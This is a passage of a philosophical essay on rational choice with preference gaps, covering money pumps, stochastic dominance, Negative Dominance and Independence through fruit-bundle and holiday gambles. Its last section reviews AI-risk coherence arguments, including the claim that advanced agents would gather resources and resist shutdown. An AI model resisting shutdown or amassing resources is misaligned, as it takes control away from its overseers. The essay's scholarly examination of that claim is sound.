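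This reasoning counts each kind of good separately, as we did when we showed that the fruit trades amount to two good bets. It won't persuade someone who, like Lederman, distrusts weighing a gain in one world against a loss in another. Francis and Gustafsson offer such a reader an argument that never weighs A against B.

### An argument in three swaps

The argument has three premises:

- Transitivity, for weak preference.
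- The Sure-Thing Principle: if two gambles give the same outcome in some states, the agent can ignore those states when it compares them.
- Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference: if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, the agent doesn't mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails.

We need a third outcome, C, which is worse than both A and B in every respect. Francis and Gustafsson use poison. For the fruit agent, C could be (-3,-3). Now take four gambles over three equally likely states:

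| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give B in state 2, so the agent can ignore that state. This leaves an even chance of A or C in both gambles, with the states swapped. A is better than C in every respect, so the agent is indifferent.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both give A in state 3. This leaves an even chance of B or C, and again the agent is indifferent.
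3. Gambles 3 and 4 both give B in state 1. This leaves A or C, and the agent is indifferent once more.
4. By Transitivity, the agent is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give C in state 3. If the agent ignores that state, it must be indifferent between A in state 1 with B in state 2, and B in state 1 with A in state 2. So it doesn't mind which way round a coin assigns A and B.
5. The sweetened gamble is a dollar better in every world than one that gives B on heads and A on tails, so the agent prefers it to that one. The agent is indifferent between that one and the plain gamble, by step 4. By Transitivity, it prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain gamble.

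One objection is that the coin-flip premise already assumes stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that doubts about stochastic dominance arose from cases with preference gaps, and the premise applies only where there are none. Someone who rejected the premise would think it might matter whether a coin gives you the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. Another objection is that the premise implicitly measures A and B on a common scale, by how far each is above C. But an apple and an orange can each be better than poison without there being any fact about which is better by more.

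That leaves the defender of refusal to reject either Transitivity or the Sure-Thing Principle. Some people already reject the Sure-Thing Principle because the economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem reasonable but violate it. Francis and Gustafsson don't think those choices are rational. Doody thinks defenders of principles like Competitiveness should reject Transitivity, and the four gambles show what this would involve. An agent that permits refusal because it looks only at what happens within each world will agree to all three swaps but still say it has a gap between gambles 1 and 4.

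Such an agent can lose its dollar. Suppose it starts with gamble 4 plus an extra dollar in states 1 and 2. It may swap this for gamble 1, because it prefers neither outcome in state 1 or state 2 and the outcomes are the same in state 3. It can then swap gamble 1 for 2, 2 for 3 and 3 for 4, indifferent each time. It ends with gamble 4 but without the extra dollar, and it has gained nothing in state 3. As with the other pumps, the agent could prevent this by planning from the start not to end with gamble 4. But it would need that plan to avoid a loss even though it was indifferent, with no gap, in every swap after the first.

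### What each side gives up

Doody presents the conflict as an impossibility result. No theory that allows gaps can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- Neutrality: if two gambles give the same prizes with the same probabilities, the agent must be indifferent between them.
- Strict dominance: if one gamble gives a preferred outcome in every state, the agent must prefer it.
- Sensitivity to sweetening: if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it must prefer X to Z.
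- Never worse: if the agent doesn't prefer the other gamble's outcome in any state, it needn't prefer the other gamble.

The proof starts from Neutrality, which implies that the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives A on heads and B on tails and the reversed gamble. Strict dominance implies that adding a dollar to the reversed gamble improves it. Sensitivity to sweetening then implies that the agent prefers the reversed gamble with the dollar to the first gamble, which contradicts the last condition.

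Hare, Bader and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz keep Neutrality and drop the never-worse condition. Schoenfield and Bales and colleagues drop Neutrality because which prize goes with which state affects what you can know about how your options compare, and they keep something like the never-worse condition. As Doody notes, each side's best reason for its own principle is also a reason against the other principle. Francis and Gustafsson's argument counts more against those who drop Neutrality, since it reaches Neutrality's verdict about A and B without assuming Neutrality.

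Doody then uses a case called Pay or Roll to derive a contradiction from conditions he considers less controversial. He now applies the never-worse condition only to options that are also likely to be better. The sweetener is now $20. You can pay $2.50 and take the sweetened box, or roll a die for free. If you roll a one, you get the plain box. Otherwise, you get the sweetened box.

| | Heads, roll 1 | Heads, roll 2–6 | Tails, roll 1 | Tails, roll 2–6 |
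|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 |
| Roll | B | A + $20 | A | B + $20 |

Rolling is never worse, and five times in six it is better by $2.50, so surely you may roll. But prospectism requires you to pay, since paying gets you $17.50 for certain and rolling gets you only $16.67 on average. Doody reaches the same conclusion without Neutrality. He replaces it with a condition that applies only when there is no gap in any state. Under this condition, the agent must be indifferent if the possible advantages of each option, weighted by their probabilities, are equal. Together with dominance and transitivity, this condition implies that you must prefer paying. The proof uses two intermediate options, the plain box with a sure $17 and the plain box with a five-in-six chance of $20.25 (worth $16.875 on average).

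This case is harder for Hare than the original because the option he forbids will now probably leave you $2.50 better off. Doody says that prospectists owe an explanation of how rolling could be irrational, and the bookkeeping from the lawyer-and-poet case seems to provide one. On a roll of one, you lose $17.50 and swap holidays. Within each world, the difference between the holidays obscures this loss, but you still lose the money. A one-in-six chance of losing $17.50 costs about $2.92, and a five-in-six chance of gaining $2.50 is worth about $2.08. The holiday swaps cancel out across heads and tails. Whether this counts as an explanation depends on whether you accept cancelling across worlds, which is the point the two sides dispute.

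### The same gamble with two people

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, since renamed *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, also take the conflict with stochastic dominance to be a strong argument against judging world by world. They then move the sweetener from one person's gamble to a gamble that affects two people. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's:

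| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person artist, second banker | First person banker, second artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both improved artists | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either life under both lotteries, but the artist's life is a little better under lottery 2. Lottery 2 therefore gives each person better chances at the same prizes. This makes it better according to a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, which compares lotteries by stochastic dominance for each person separately, provided that nobody's chance of existing changes.

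But no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1. Under Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second, so lottery 2 can't be better. Tarsney and colleagues present this mainly as an argument that lives are comparable after all. They think the most natural response for people who reject that conclusion is to drop Negative Dominance.

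The principle that judges lotteries world by world implies Negative Dominance, so anyone who gives up Negative Dominance has to give up that principle too. Someone who believes in incomparable lives, accepts Personal Good and drops Negative Dominance therefore can't appeal to the world-by-world principle to justify leaving the dollar in the holiday case.

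## Must an agent prefer a gamble when it prefers none of the possible results?

In the holiday case, the agent prefers one of the sweetened gamble's prizes to one of the plain gamble's, since skiing with an extra dollar is better than skiing without it, although the two prizes fall in different worlds. But the fruit gamble gives (4,-2) on heads and (-2,4) on tails, and the agent prefers neither result to its present stock of (0,0), so stochastic dominance doesn't favour the gamble. The only reason to prefer it is that it gives more of both fruits on average.

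Lederman shows the difference by swapping prizes between worlds. If the sweetened gamble's prizes were swapped, it would give A plus a dollar on heads and B plus a dollar on tails. It would then beat the plain gamble in every world, and Hare argues that nobody should care about the swap. If we swap the results of the fruit gamble, the agent still gets either (4,-2) or (-2,4), and it still prefers neither to (0,0). Hare's argument for taking the sweetened gamble therefore doesn't settle whether to take the fruit gamble.

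### What Negative Dominance requires

Under Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers lottery f to lottery g must prefer some possible result of f to some possible result of g, whichever worlds those results fall in. Equivalently, if the agent prefers no possible result of f to any possible result of g, it doesn't prefer f to g. Keeping (0,0) counts as a lottery with a single result, so an agent that obeys the axiom doesn't prefer the fruit gamble to keeping what it has.

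If an agent has complete preferences and prefers no result of gamble f to any result of gamble g, it must like the worst result of g at least as much as the best result of f. Every plausible theory of choice, including those that permit risk aversion, then implies that the agent weakly prefers g, and so does not prefer f.

This argument fails when preferences have gaps, because an agent can then fail to prefer x to y without liking y at least as much. Lederman nevertheless finds Negative Dominance just as plausible with gaps as without them. He compares it with the universally accepted principle that an agent who prefers every result of f to every result of g prefers f to g. Replacing both instances of "prefers" with "doesn't prefer" gives Negative Dominance. This similarity of form seems weak support to me. An agent with complete preferences has a positive reason to be content with g, which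 is sure to turn out at least as well as f. The fruit agent has no such assurance about (0,0).

Hare's principle of recognition also permits the agent to refuse the fruit gamble, but it is much stronger than Negative Dominance. Lederman separates the two principles with a pair of bets, given here in fruit:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple bet | (-4,0) | (4,0) | (0,0) |
| Orange bet | (0,-2) | (0,4) | (0,1) |

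An agent that values each fruit linearly and doesn't mind risk is indifferent between the apple bet and no bet, and prefers the orange bet to no bet, so it prefers the orange bet to the apple bet. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, it doesn't prefer the orange bet's result to the apple bet's. On heads, the orange bet leaves it with four more apples and two fewer oranges than the apple bet would. On tails, it leaves it with four fewer apples and four more oranges. Recognition therefore permits the agent to take the apple bet. Negative Dominance allows it to prefer the orange bet, because it prefers gaining four oranges, a possible result of the orange bet, to losing four apples, a possible result of the apple bet.

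Lederman takes this as a strong argument against recognition, since each bet involves only one fruit and the agent has complete preferences over amounts of any one fruit. He suggests that people drawn to recognition would do better to accept Negative Dominance.

### The conflict with expected value

Lederman's Proposition 2.1 shows that four conditions on preferences over lotteries of fruit can't all hold if weak preference is transitive and every lottery is at least as good as itself.

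- Pareto: the agent weakly prefers a bundle to another if it has at least as much of both fruits.
- Converse Pareto: the agent weakly prefers a bundle to another only if it has at least as much of both fruits.
- Expectationalism: the agent is indifferent between a lottery and a sure gain of its expected bundle.
- Negative Dominance.

The proof uses only the fruit gamble:

1. The gamble's expected bundle is (1,1), so by Expectationalism the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a sure (1,1).
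2. By Pareto, the agent weakly prefers (1,1) to (0,0). By Converse Pareto, it doesn't weakly prefer (0,0) to (1,1). So it strictly prefers (1,1).
3. By transitivity, it strictly prefers the gamble to (0,0).
4. By Converse Pareto, it prefers neither (4,-2) nor (-2,4) to (0,0), because each has less of one fruit.
5. By Negative Dominance, it therefore doesn't prefer the gamble to (0,0), which contradicts step 3.

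The fruit agent, which counts apples and oranges separately, satisfies Expectationalism automatically, so it violates Negative Dominance. Lederman's first reaction is to blame Expectationalism, which treats the Hard Game and the Easy Game alike.

### Why the unranked bundles have a hole in the middle

Converse Pareto implies that the agent can't rank any trade in which it loses some of one fruit, however much it gains of the other. The proof needs only a much weaker assumption, that there are two bundles the agent can't rank against (0,0) and a bundle on the straight line between them that it can. For example, the fruit agent can't rank (4,-2) or (-2,4) against (0,0), but it prefers their midpoint, (1,1), to (0,0).

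A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The set of bundles unranked against (0,0) isn't convex. On a graph with apples on one axis and oranges on the other, it consists of the two opposite quarters where one fruit goes up and the other goes down. Any straight line from one quarter to the other passes through bundles with more of both fruits, bundles with less of both, or (0,0) itself, and the agent can rank all of those against (0,0).

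For the set to be convex, every gap would have to involve trades in the same direction. For example, the agent could be unsure about giving up oranges for apples, but never about giving up apples for oranges. Lederman finds this very implausible. It is impossible for an agent whose preferences depend only on the differences between bundles. If such an agent has a gap between (0,0) and (4,-2), it must also have one between (-4,2) and (0,0), because the second pair is the first with four apples removed from each bundle and two oranges added to each.

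Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied the convex case in 2008, using a stronger axiom that they call the Vagueness Sure Thing. Suppose an agent can't rank f₁ against g₁ and can't rank f₂ against g₂. Under this axiom, it also can't rank a mixture of f₁ and f₂ against a mixture of g₁ and g₂ in the same proportions. Together with some other natural axioms, the Vagueness Sure Thing makes the set of unranked lotteries convex.

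Their axiom is stronger than Negative Dominance in two ways. It applies to lotteries as well as to sure results, and it applies as soon as there is *some* way of pairing up the parts of the two mixtures so that each pair is unranked. Negative Dominance applies only if the agent prefers no result of one lottery to any result of the other. Compare these two coin tosses:

| | One result | The other result |
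|---|---|---|
| Smaller toss | (3,-2) | (-2,3) |
| Larger toss | (4,-2) | (-2,4) |

The agent can't rank (4,-2) against (-2,3), or (-2,4) against (3,-2), so under the Vagueness Sure Thing it can't rank the two tosses. Yet the larger toss stochastically dominates the smaller one, because it gives the same chances of the same trades, each with one extra piece of fruit. The added dollar produces the same conflict. Negative Dominance doesn't apply here, because the agent prefers (4,-2) to (3,-2).

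### How Independence brings the preference back

Giving up Expectationalism doesn't end the conflict. Lederman replaces it with Unidimensional Expectations, which applies only when all the possible results of a lottery have the same number of apples or the same number of oranges. Under this condition, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and its expected bundle. Lederman regards this as nearly true by definition, since this is what it means to value each fruit linearly without minding risk. Averaging also loses nothing, because only one fruit varies.

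His main result, Proposition 2.2, is that Pareto, Converse Pareto, Unidimensional Expectations, Independence and Negative Dominance are inconsistent. The proof uses a four-sided die:

| Roll | Plain die | Improved die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4,0) | (4,0) |
| 2 | (-4,0) | (-4,4) |
| 3 | (0,4) | (0,4) |
| 4 | (0,-4) | (4,-4) |

1. The plain die combines two bets. Rolls 1 and 2 are an even bet of four apples, and rolls 3 and 4 are an even bet of four oranges. By Unidimensional Expectations, the agent is indifferent between each bet and (0,0).
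2. By Independence, it is also indifferent between (0,0) and a coin toss that decides which bet it plays. That toss gives the same chances of the same results as the plain die.
3. The improved die adds four oranges on roll 2 and four apples on roll 4. By Pareto, Converse Pareto and Independence, the agent prefers it to the plain die, and so to (0,0).
4. Now group the improved die's results differently. Rolls 1 and 4 both bring four apples, with either no loss of oranges or a loss of four. By Unidimensional Expectations, the agent is indifferent between an even chance of these and a sure (4,-2). In the same way, it is indifferent between an even chance of rolls 2 and 3 and a sure (-2,4).
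5. By Independence, it is indifferent between the improved die and an even chance of (4,-2) and (-2,4), which is the fruit gamble.
6. So it prefers the fruit gamble to (0,0), although it prefers neither result. This violates Negative Dominance.

When both fruits vary, the proof compares lotteries by using Independence to split them up and recombine the parts differently. It doesn't assume that the agent evaluates such lotteries by their expected bundles.

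Milder agents face the same conflict. Take the one that is sure an orange is worth between half an apple and two apples, and so has a gap between (0,0) and each of (4,-3) and (-3,4). Lederman adapts the die to agents of this kind by changing the stakes, but the even splits in his proof work only if the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. This agent's highest rate is exactly four times its lowest, so we need uneven splits:

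- The agent is indifferent between a sure (4,-3) and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of (4,0) and a 10 per cent chance of (4,-30).
- It is likewise indifferent between a sure (-3,4) and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of (0,4) and a 10 per cent chance of (-30,4).
- Make both lotteries worse by removing the four apples from (4,-30) and the four oranges from (-30,4).
- An even mixture of the two is now a coin toss between a bet in apples and a bet in oranges. Each bet has a 90 per cent chance of winning four pieces and a 10 per cent chance of losing thirty, so each is worth 0.6 of a piece.

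By Independence, the agent prefers an even chance of (4,-3) and (-3,4) to an even chance of (0.6,0) and (0,0.6), and it prefers this second gamble to (0,0). The same method works for any range of rates, however narrow, if the chance of the large loss is small enough.

Lederman shows that dropping the assumption that the agent values fruit linearly does little to resolve the conflict. The conflict remains if every bet in one fruit is equivalent to some sure amount between its best and worst results, and every intermediate amount is equivalent to some bet on the extremes. An agent can meet both conditions even if it values each additional apple less than the last. The odds in the final gamble may then be uneven, but the agent must still prefer a gamble when it prefers none of the possible results.

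An agent can satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance if its set of utility functions contains every function that never decreases as fruit is added. But the agent then has no preference between (0,0) and an even chance of winning a hundred apples or losing one, since one of its functions gives (0,0) a value of 1 and any bundle with fewer apples a value of 0. It satisfies both principles by having almost no views about risk, even when only one fruit is involved.

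### Keeping Independence

Anyone who accepts Independence, incomplete preferences and ordinary preferences over bets in a single fruit must also accept that the agent is required to prefer the fruit gamble. Lederman proves that for an agent with a multi-utility representation, Unidimensional Expectations implies full Expectationalism, given Pareto and Converse Pareto. Every utility function in the set must be linear in apples and linear in oranges, and the value of an apple can't depend on how many oranges the agent has. Each function therefore has a fixed positive exchange rate between apples and oranges, and the gamble has the higher expected utility on every such function.

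This option has a well-developed theory, but Lederman also wants an explanation. If the agent cares about gambles only because of their prizes, it is hard to see what could make it prefer this one. He says defenders of Independence must hold that the agent is required to care about "global features" of gambles, which don't belong to any of the prizes. He borrows Schoenfield's charge of an expected-value fetish. He thinks the charge fails in the added-dollar case, where stochastic dominance is enough to explain the preference, but succeeds here.

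He offers one reply on their behalf. Suppose apples and oranges have a true exchange rate, but it is indeterminate what that rate is. If an orange is worth k apples, then (4,-2) is worth 4 − 2k and (-2,4) is worth 4k − 2. These add up to 2 + 2k, so at any positive rate at least one of the two trades is better than (0,0). Which one depends on k. Neither trade is determinately better than (0,0), but the gamble is, because it is worth more than (0,0) at every positive rate. An agent that cares about what is determinately better could sensibly prefer the gamble to (0,0) without preferring either result. This reply doesn't help people who think there is no true rate, who are among those most likely to believe in rational gaps.

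Lederman doesn't consider a simpler reply. The fruit gamble combines a good bet in apples with a good bet in oranges. If any reason in favour of a gamble must come from a reason in favour of its outcomes, as Francis and Gustafsson propose, then the agent's liking for each fruit explains why she prefers the gamble, and she needs no preference between whole bundles. But this won't satisfy Lederman, who distrusts weighing a gain in one world against a loss in another.

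### Giving up Independence

Lederman's alternative theory still uses expected values where they seem harmless. He calls a lottery "good" if the agent can rank every pair of its possible results. An even chance of (4,4) and (-2,-2) is good, and so is any bet that involves only one fruit. The fruit gamble is not good, because the agent can't rank (4,-2) against (-2,4). Under Lederman's axiom of Good Expectations, the agent is indifferent between a good lottery and its expected bundle.

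Good Expectations, Stochastic Dominance and Negative Dominance are consistent with each other, given Pareto and Converse Pareto (Proposition 3.1). The proof uses the fact that a good lottery has a best and a worst result, and its expected bundle always lies between them. For example, a lottery with an equal chance of (0,0), (0,3) and (3,3) has the expected bundle (1,2). The agent can't rank (1,2) against (0,3), but it prefers (3,3) to (1,2) and (1,2) to (0,0).

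Suppose the theory implies that the agent prefers one good lottery to another because the first has a better expected bundle. The first lottery's best result is at least as good as its expected bundle, and the second lottery's expected bundle is at least as good as its worst result. So the agent prefers some result of the first lottery to some result of the second, as Negative Dominance requires. Such a pair still exists if we improve the first lottery or worsen the second by stochastic dominance.

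An agent that follows this theory takes the added dollar, because stochastic dominance requires it. It values bets in a single fruit in the ordinary way, and it satisfies Independence whenever it can rank all the results of the lotteries involved. It can still decline the fruit gamble. This theory seems better than recognition, which permits the agent to decline the dollar and conflicts with the ordinary way of valuing bets in a single fruit.

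The cost is that Independence fails in places where the agent has no obvious reason to abandon it:

- It is indifferent between (0,0) and an even bet of four apples, and between (0,0) and an even bet of four oranges. But it isn't indifferent between (0,0) and a coin toss that decides which of these bets it plays.
- It is indifferent between (4,-2) and an even chance of rolls 1 and 4 on the improved die, and between (-2,4) and an even chance of rolls 2 and 3. But it isn't indifferent between the fruit gamble and the improved die.

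Either failure would block the proof of Proposition 2.2, and Lederman says a better theory would need only one of them. He doesn't know whether such a theory exists.

Lederman can't use the explanation given by people who reject Independence for other reasons. They usually start from Allais's choices, in which people seem to care about having a guaranteed minimum. That would explain why some people may violate Independence, but Lederman needs a reason why an agent that is neutral about risk must violate it. He also has no simple formula for the value of a lottery under his theory, and no single idea from which its axioms follow. He ends up undecided between this theory and the standard one.

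### Giving up gaps

The conflict disappears if the agent's preferences are complete. An agent that values an orange at exactly one apple prefers both trades to (0,0), so its preference for the gamble needs no special explanation. Lederman therefore considers the puzzle some evidence, but not strong evidence, that rational preferences must be complete.

He first asks why complete preferences would be required. Suppose that neither (4,-2) nor (0,0) is better for Mira, that they aren't equally good, and that she knows this. If someone told her that she must still form a preference, she could fairly ask why. So he thinks the puzzle supports requiring complete preferences only as far as it supports the claim that betterness itself is complete.

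He then doubts that it gives that claim much support. The worth of a bundle of dollar bills depends only on how many there are, while the worth of a casino gamble may depend on how someone feels about risk, so difficulty in comparing gambles doesn't cast doubt on how we count the bills. Likewise, betterness among lives or bundles of fruit might have gaps even if those gaps make it hard to say which gambles are better. This defends gaps against the puzzle, but it leaves open what an agent that has them should do when offered the gamble.

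### Can a mixture be better than its parts?

The simplest argument for Negative Dominance is that the agent will receive either (4,-2) or (-2,4), never their average, and it already knows that it won't prefer either to what it has now. But if knowing this permits the agent to refuse the fruit gamble, the same reasoning should also permit it to pass up the dollar in the holiday case, which Stochastic Dominance forbids.

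Lederman has another argument that avoids this problem. Suppose Mira can keep what she has or make one of the two trades. She has no preference among the three options and may choose any of them. If the two trades are then replaced with a coin toss between them, it would be strange if she had to take the toss, because it can only give her a trade she was free to turn down before.

The argument depends on Mira being allowed to keep what she has in the three-way choice. Under prospectism she may not, because at any positive exchange rate at least one of the trades is better than (0,0), so no completion ranks keeping first. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule for choosing among conflicting values has the same consequence. If Mira must make one of the trades when both are available, it is unsurprising that she must take a toss between them. Lederman finds the requirement to trade implausible, since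 Mira may keep what she has when either trade is offered alone. Prospectists can answer that the second trade matters because it is better than keeping at the exchange rates where the first is not.

In August 2026, Thornley and one of his readers disagreed about a similar case, in which the gaps come from uncertain probabilities. Thornley had entered an essay competition about cluelessness, the idea that we know too little about the distant effects of our actions to say which actions are better overall. His essay appeared on 17 August, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. It won first place among 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*).

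Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so that you can't rule out a chance of half a per cent or a chance of 99.5 per cent. You can save a hundred lives if it is true, save a hundred if it is false, or save one for sure. A fair coin gives you a fourth option:

| | Expected lives saved if the claim's chance is 0.5% | Expected lives saved if the claim's chance is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
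| Bet on true | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Bet on false | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| One life for sure | 1 | 1 |
| Let the coin pick the bet | 50 | 50 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets is better than one sure life on every probability you take seriously, even though neither bet is on its own. Thornley argues that this justifies you in preferring the coin toss.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, replied that you should never have to prefer a mixture of A and B to C if you prefer neither A nor B to C. Once the coin flip has settled whether you get A or B, you will no longer prefer the result to C. He called this an unfortunate feature of comparing expected values on every probability, admitted he had no fix, and expected any fix to have its own drawbacks. Thornley agreed that the preference seems implausible, but thought the principles behind it were hard to give up.

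Clifton's principle goes further than Negative Dominance by applying the same idea to options whose results are still uncertain. Negative Dominance allows you to prefer the coin toss because it might save a hundred lives, which everybody prefers to saving one. Clifton's objection to what happens after the toss also applies to the fruit gamble, but there the agent only loses a preference and never comes to prefer backing out.

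Thornley offered a possible counterexample to Negative Dominance. If you have one gift and two people would like it equally, you might prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either of them, because the toss is fairer. Lederman's full statement of the principle already excludes such cases, because it covers only people who value gambles for their prizes.

Thornley also pointed out something that makes the preference look even stranger. By comparing expected values, you can be required to prefer a mixture to an option D although you prefer none of its parts to D, and almost all of the probability goes to a part that you think is worse than D. The fruit agent can face a gamble like this:

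| Chance | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | (1000,-1) |
| 5% | (-1,1000) |
| 90% | (-1,-1) |

This gamble averages just over 49 of each fruit, so the fruit agent prefers it to (0,0). But nine times in ten the agent loses one of each, and otherwise it gets a trade that it can't rank against (0,0). This seems to me the best case for Negative Dominance. People with complete preferences also take gambles they will probably lose, but they do so because they want the prize, whereas the fruit agent doesn't prefer any of the possible results to (0,0).

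One commenter suggested avoiding such preferences by adding more probability functions to the set, including some that link the disputed claim to how the coin lands. Thornley answered that the added functions wouldn't describe anything you could come to believe by reflecting on your evidence. Similarly, Hare's deferentialism lets the fruit agent value an orange at three apples when judging heads and at a third of an apple when judging tails. With those values, the gamble is worse in both worlds. But Lederman shows that deferentialism also permits Mira to turn down an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one, which is a serious drawback of avoiding the Hard Game this way.

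The competition didn't settle the dispute. According to *Results*, the judges saw promise in the winning essays' approaches but hadn't significantly changed their minds.

### One round and two

Under Negative Dominance, the agent can't prefer one round of the fruit gamble to none, but it can prefer two, because two rounds have an even chance of ending in (2,2), which the agent prefers to (0,0). This looks arbitrary because the second round is just another fruit gamble, and the agent can't prefer playing it to stopping, however the first toss lands. The agent can therefore prefer two rounds together without preferring to play either one.

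A defender can reply that the same thing happens when no chance is involved. The agent prefers making both promised trades to (0,0), but it doesn't prefer to make either one on its own. When an agent's preferences have gaps, it can prefer the end of a series of steps to the start without preferring any step to the one before.

Clifton's principle would treat one round and two rounds alike. Two rounds are a 50-50 gamble between what follows heads on the first toss, averaging (5,-1), and what follows tails, averaging (-1,5). The fruit agent prefers neither of these to (0,0), so the principle doesn't require it to prefer the gamble to (0,0).

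Lederman's theory leaves two rounds unranked as well, but not ten. Suppose we make each possible result of ten rounds worse by reducing the larger number in the bundle until it equals the smaller. This gives a lottery over bundles with equal numbers of apples and oranges, all of which the agent can rank, and it averages about (2.6,2.6). By Good Expectations, the agent prefers this lottery to (0,0). Ten rounds stochastically dominate it, so the agent must prefer ten rounds to none. This calculation isn't Lederman's, and six is the smallest number of rounds for which the same comparison favours playing. His agent can therefore turn down a single toss without turning down a long run of them, which greatly weakens the objection.

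The axiom's cutoff is harder to defend. Suppose the trader adds a one-in-a-million chance that the agent gains a tenth of each fruit. Negative Dominance no longer forbids the agent to prefer the gamble, even though the agent can still be almost certain that it won't prefer what it gets. Lederman's full theory leaves this gamble unranked too, so his agent still wouldn't prefer it. But then the intuition that the agent needn't want such gambles covers more cases than the axiom does, and capturing that intuition would take a stronger principle. The known candidates, recognition and the Vagueness Sure Thing, both conflict with Stochastic Dominance.

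The table compares accepting with refusing in the fruit cases, and the sweetened gamble with the plain one in the holiday case. It assumes that the fruit agent's only standards are the two fruit counts.

| | Statewise dominance | Stochastic dominance | Ex ante Pareto dominance | Negative Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two promised trades in a row | Favours accepting | Favours accepting | Favours accepting | Allows a preference for accepting |
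| Added dollar | Favours neither | Favours the sweetened gamble | Favours the sweetened gamble | Allows a preference for the sweetened gamble |
| Fruit gamble, one toss | Favours neither | Favours neither | Favours accepting | Forbids a preference for accepting |

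## What do these cases show about coherence arguments?

Lederman and his critics disagree about what an agent with gaps ought to prefer. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI ask instead how such an agent will behave, and they often answer with a coherence argument:

1. Unless an agent acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy.
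2. A sufficiently advanced artificial agent won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So a sufficiently advanced artificial agent will act as though it were maximising expected utility.

Supporters often add that such an agent would gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. They usually present the first premise as proven. Wentworth and Lorell open *Why Not Subagents?* with typical wording: either a system's behaviour maximises some utility function "or it is throwing away resources".

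### The theorems people cite

In 2023, Thornley objected that nobody has proved this premise. He went through the theorems people cite for it and found none that connects failing to maximise expected utility with dominated strategies.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if the expected value of a utility function represents them. The fruit agent violates one of these axioms, completeness, so no single utility function represents its preferences. We can't infer from the theorem whether this harms the agent, because the theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Leonard Savage's theorem has the same form, except that Savage derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

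Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, since someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But these arguments apply only to beliefs, and the fruit agent's beliefs about the coin obey those laws.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so his whole case depends on his money pump for completeness. That pump fails against an agent that never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Thornley adds that a money-pump argument isn't a theorem, because it needs an assumption about how agents choose, and that the pump for completeness assumes they don't follow this policy.

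Thornley traces the original claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and assumed that any transitive ranking must rank every pair of options.

The Complete Class Theorem, from statistics, is the best candidate on the list because it is actually about dominated policies. Suppose someone who cares only about apples is about to draw a ball from an urn and has no idea how likely it is to be red or black. A fair coin flip determines which bet the trader offers. On heads, the bet wins four apples if the ball is red and loses two if it is black. On tails, it loses two apples if the ball is red and wins four if it is black.

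| Policy | Average apples if red | Average apples if black |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only on heads | 2 | −1 |
| Accept only on tails | −1 | 2 |

By the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance. Refusing the heads bet makes sense only if the chance of red is at most one third, and refusing the tails bet only if it is at least two thirds. No probability of red meets both conditions, and accepting both bets does better than refusing both whatever the colour.

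These numbers are the same as the fruit agent's, with red and black in place of apples and oranges. But each cell of the table can hold a single number only because this person already ranks all the outcomes. The theorem assumes complete preferences, so nobody can use it to show that preferences must be complete.

### One exchange rate for every world

The match between the two tables suggests a theorem that does cover the fruit agent. In that theorem, the coin's odds are known, and the agent's utility functions take the place of the unknown states.

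Suppose there are finitely many worlds, options and utility functions. The agent knows the probability of each world, sees which world it is in before it chooses, and may choose at random. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its expected values under each utility function. These points form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. In the fruit game, it is a parallelogram with corners at (0,0), (2,-1), (1,1) and (-1,2).

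*A policy is not ex ante Pareto-dominated exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the expected utilities in which every weight is positive.*

This is a standard result about linear optimisation with several objectives. If a policy maximises such a sum, no other policy can dominate it, because a dominating policy would do at least as well under every function and better under some, and so would have a higher sum.

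Now suppose that no policy dominates the one at point V. Then no direction in which the agent can move from V by changing its policy is a pure improvement, meaning one that raises some expected value without lowering another. Because the polytope has finitely many corners, the reachable directions form a closed cone. A flat surface through V can therefore have every pure improvement strictly on one side and every reachable direction on the other side or on the surface itself. The slope of the surface gives the weights. Each weight must be positive, because raising one expected value and leaving the rest unchanged is a pure improvement.

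The flat faces matter here because if the reachable points filled a round disc, no point would dominate the topmost one, but it would have the highest weighted sum only if the horizontal coordinate had zero weight.

The weights also have to be the same in every world. A policy's weighted sum is an average, over the worlds, of the weighted value of what the agent chooses in each. Since the agent can change its choice in one world without changing its choices in the others, a policy maximizes this average only if its choice in every world of positive probability is best by those weights.

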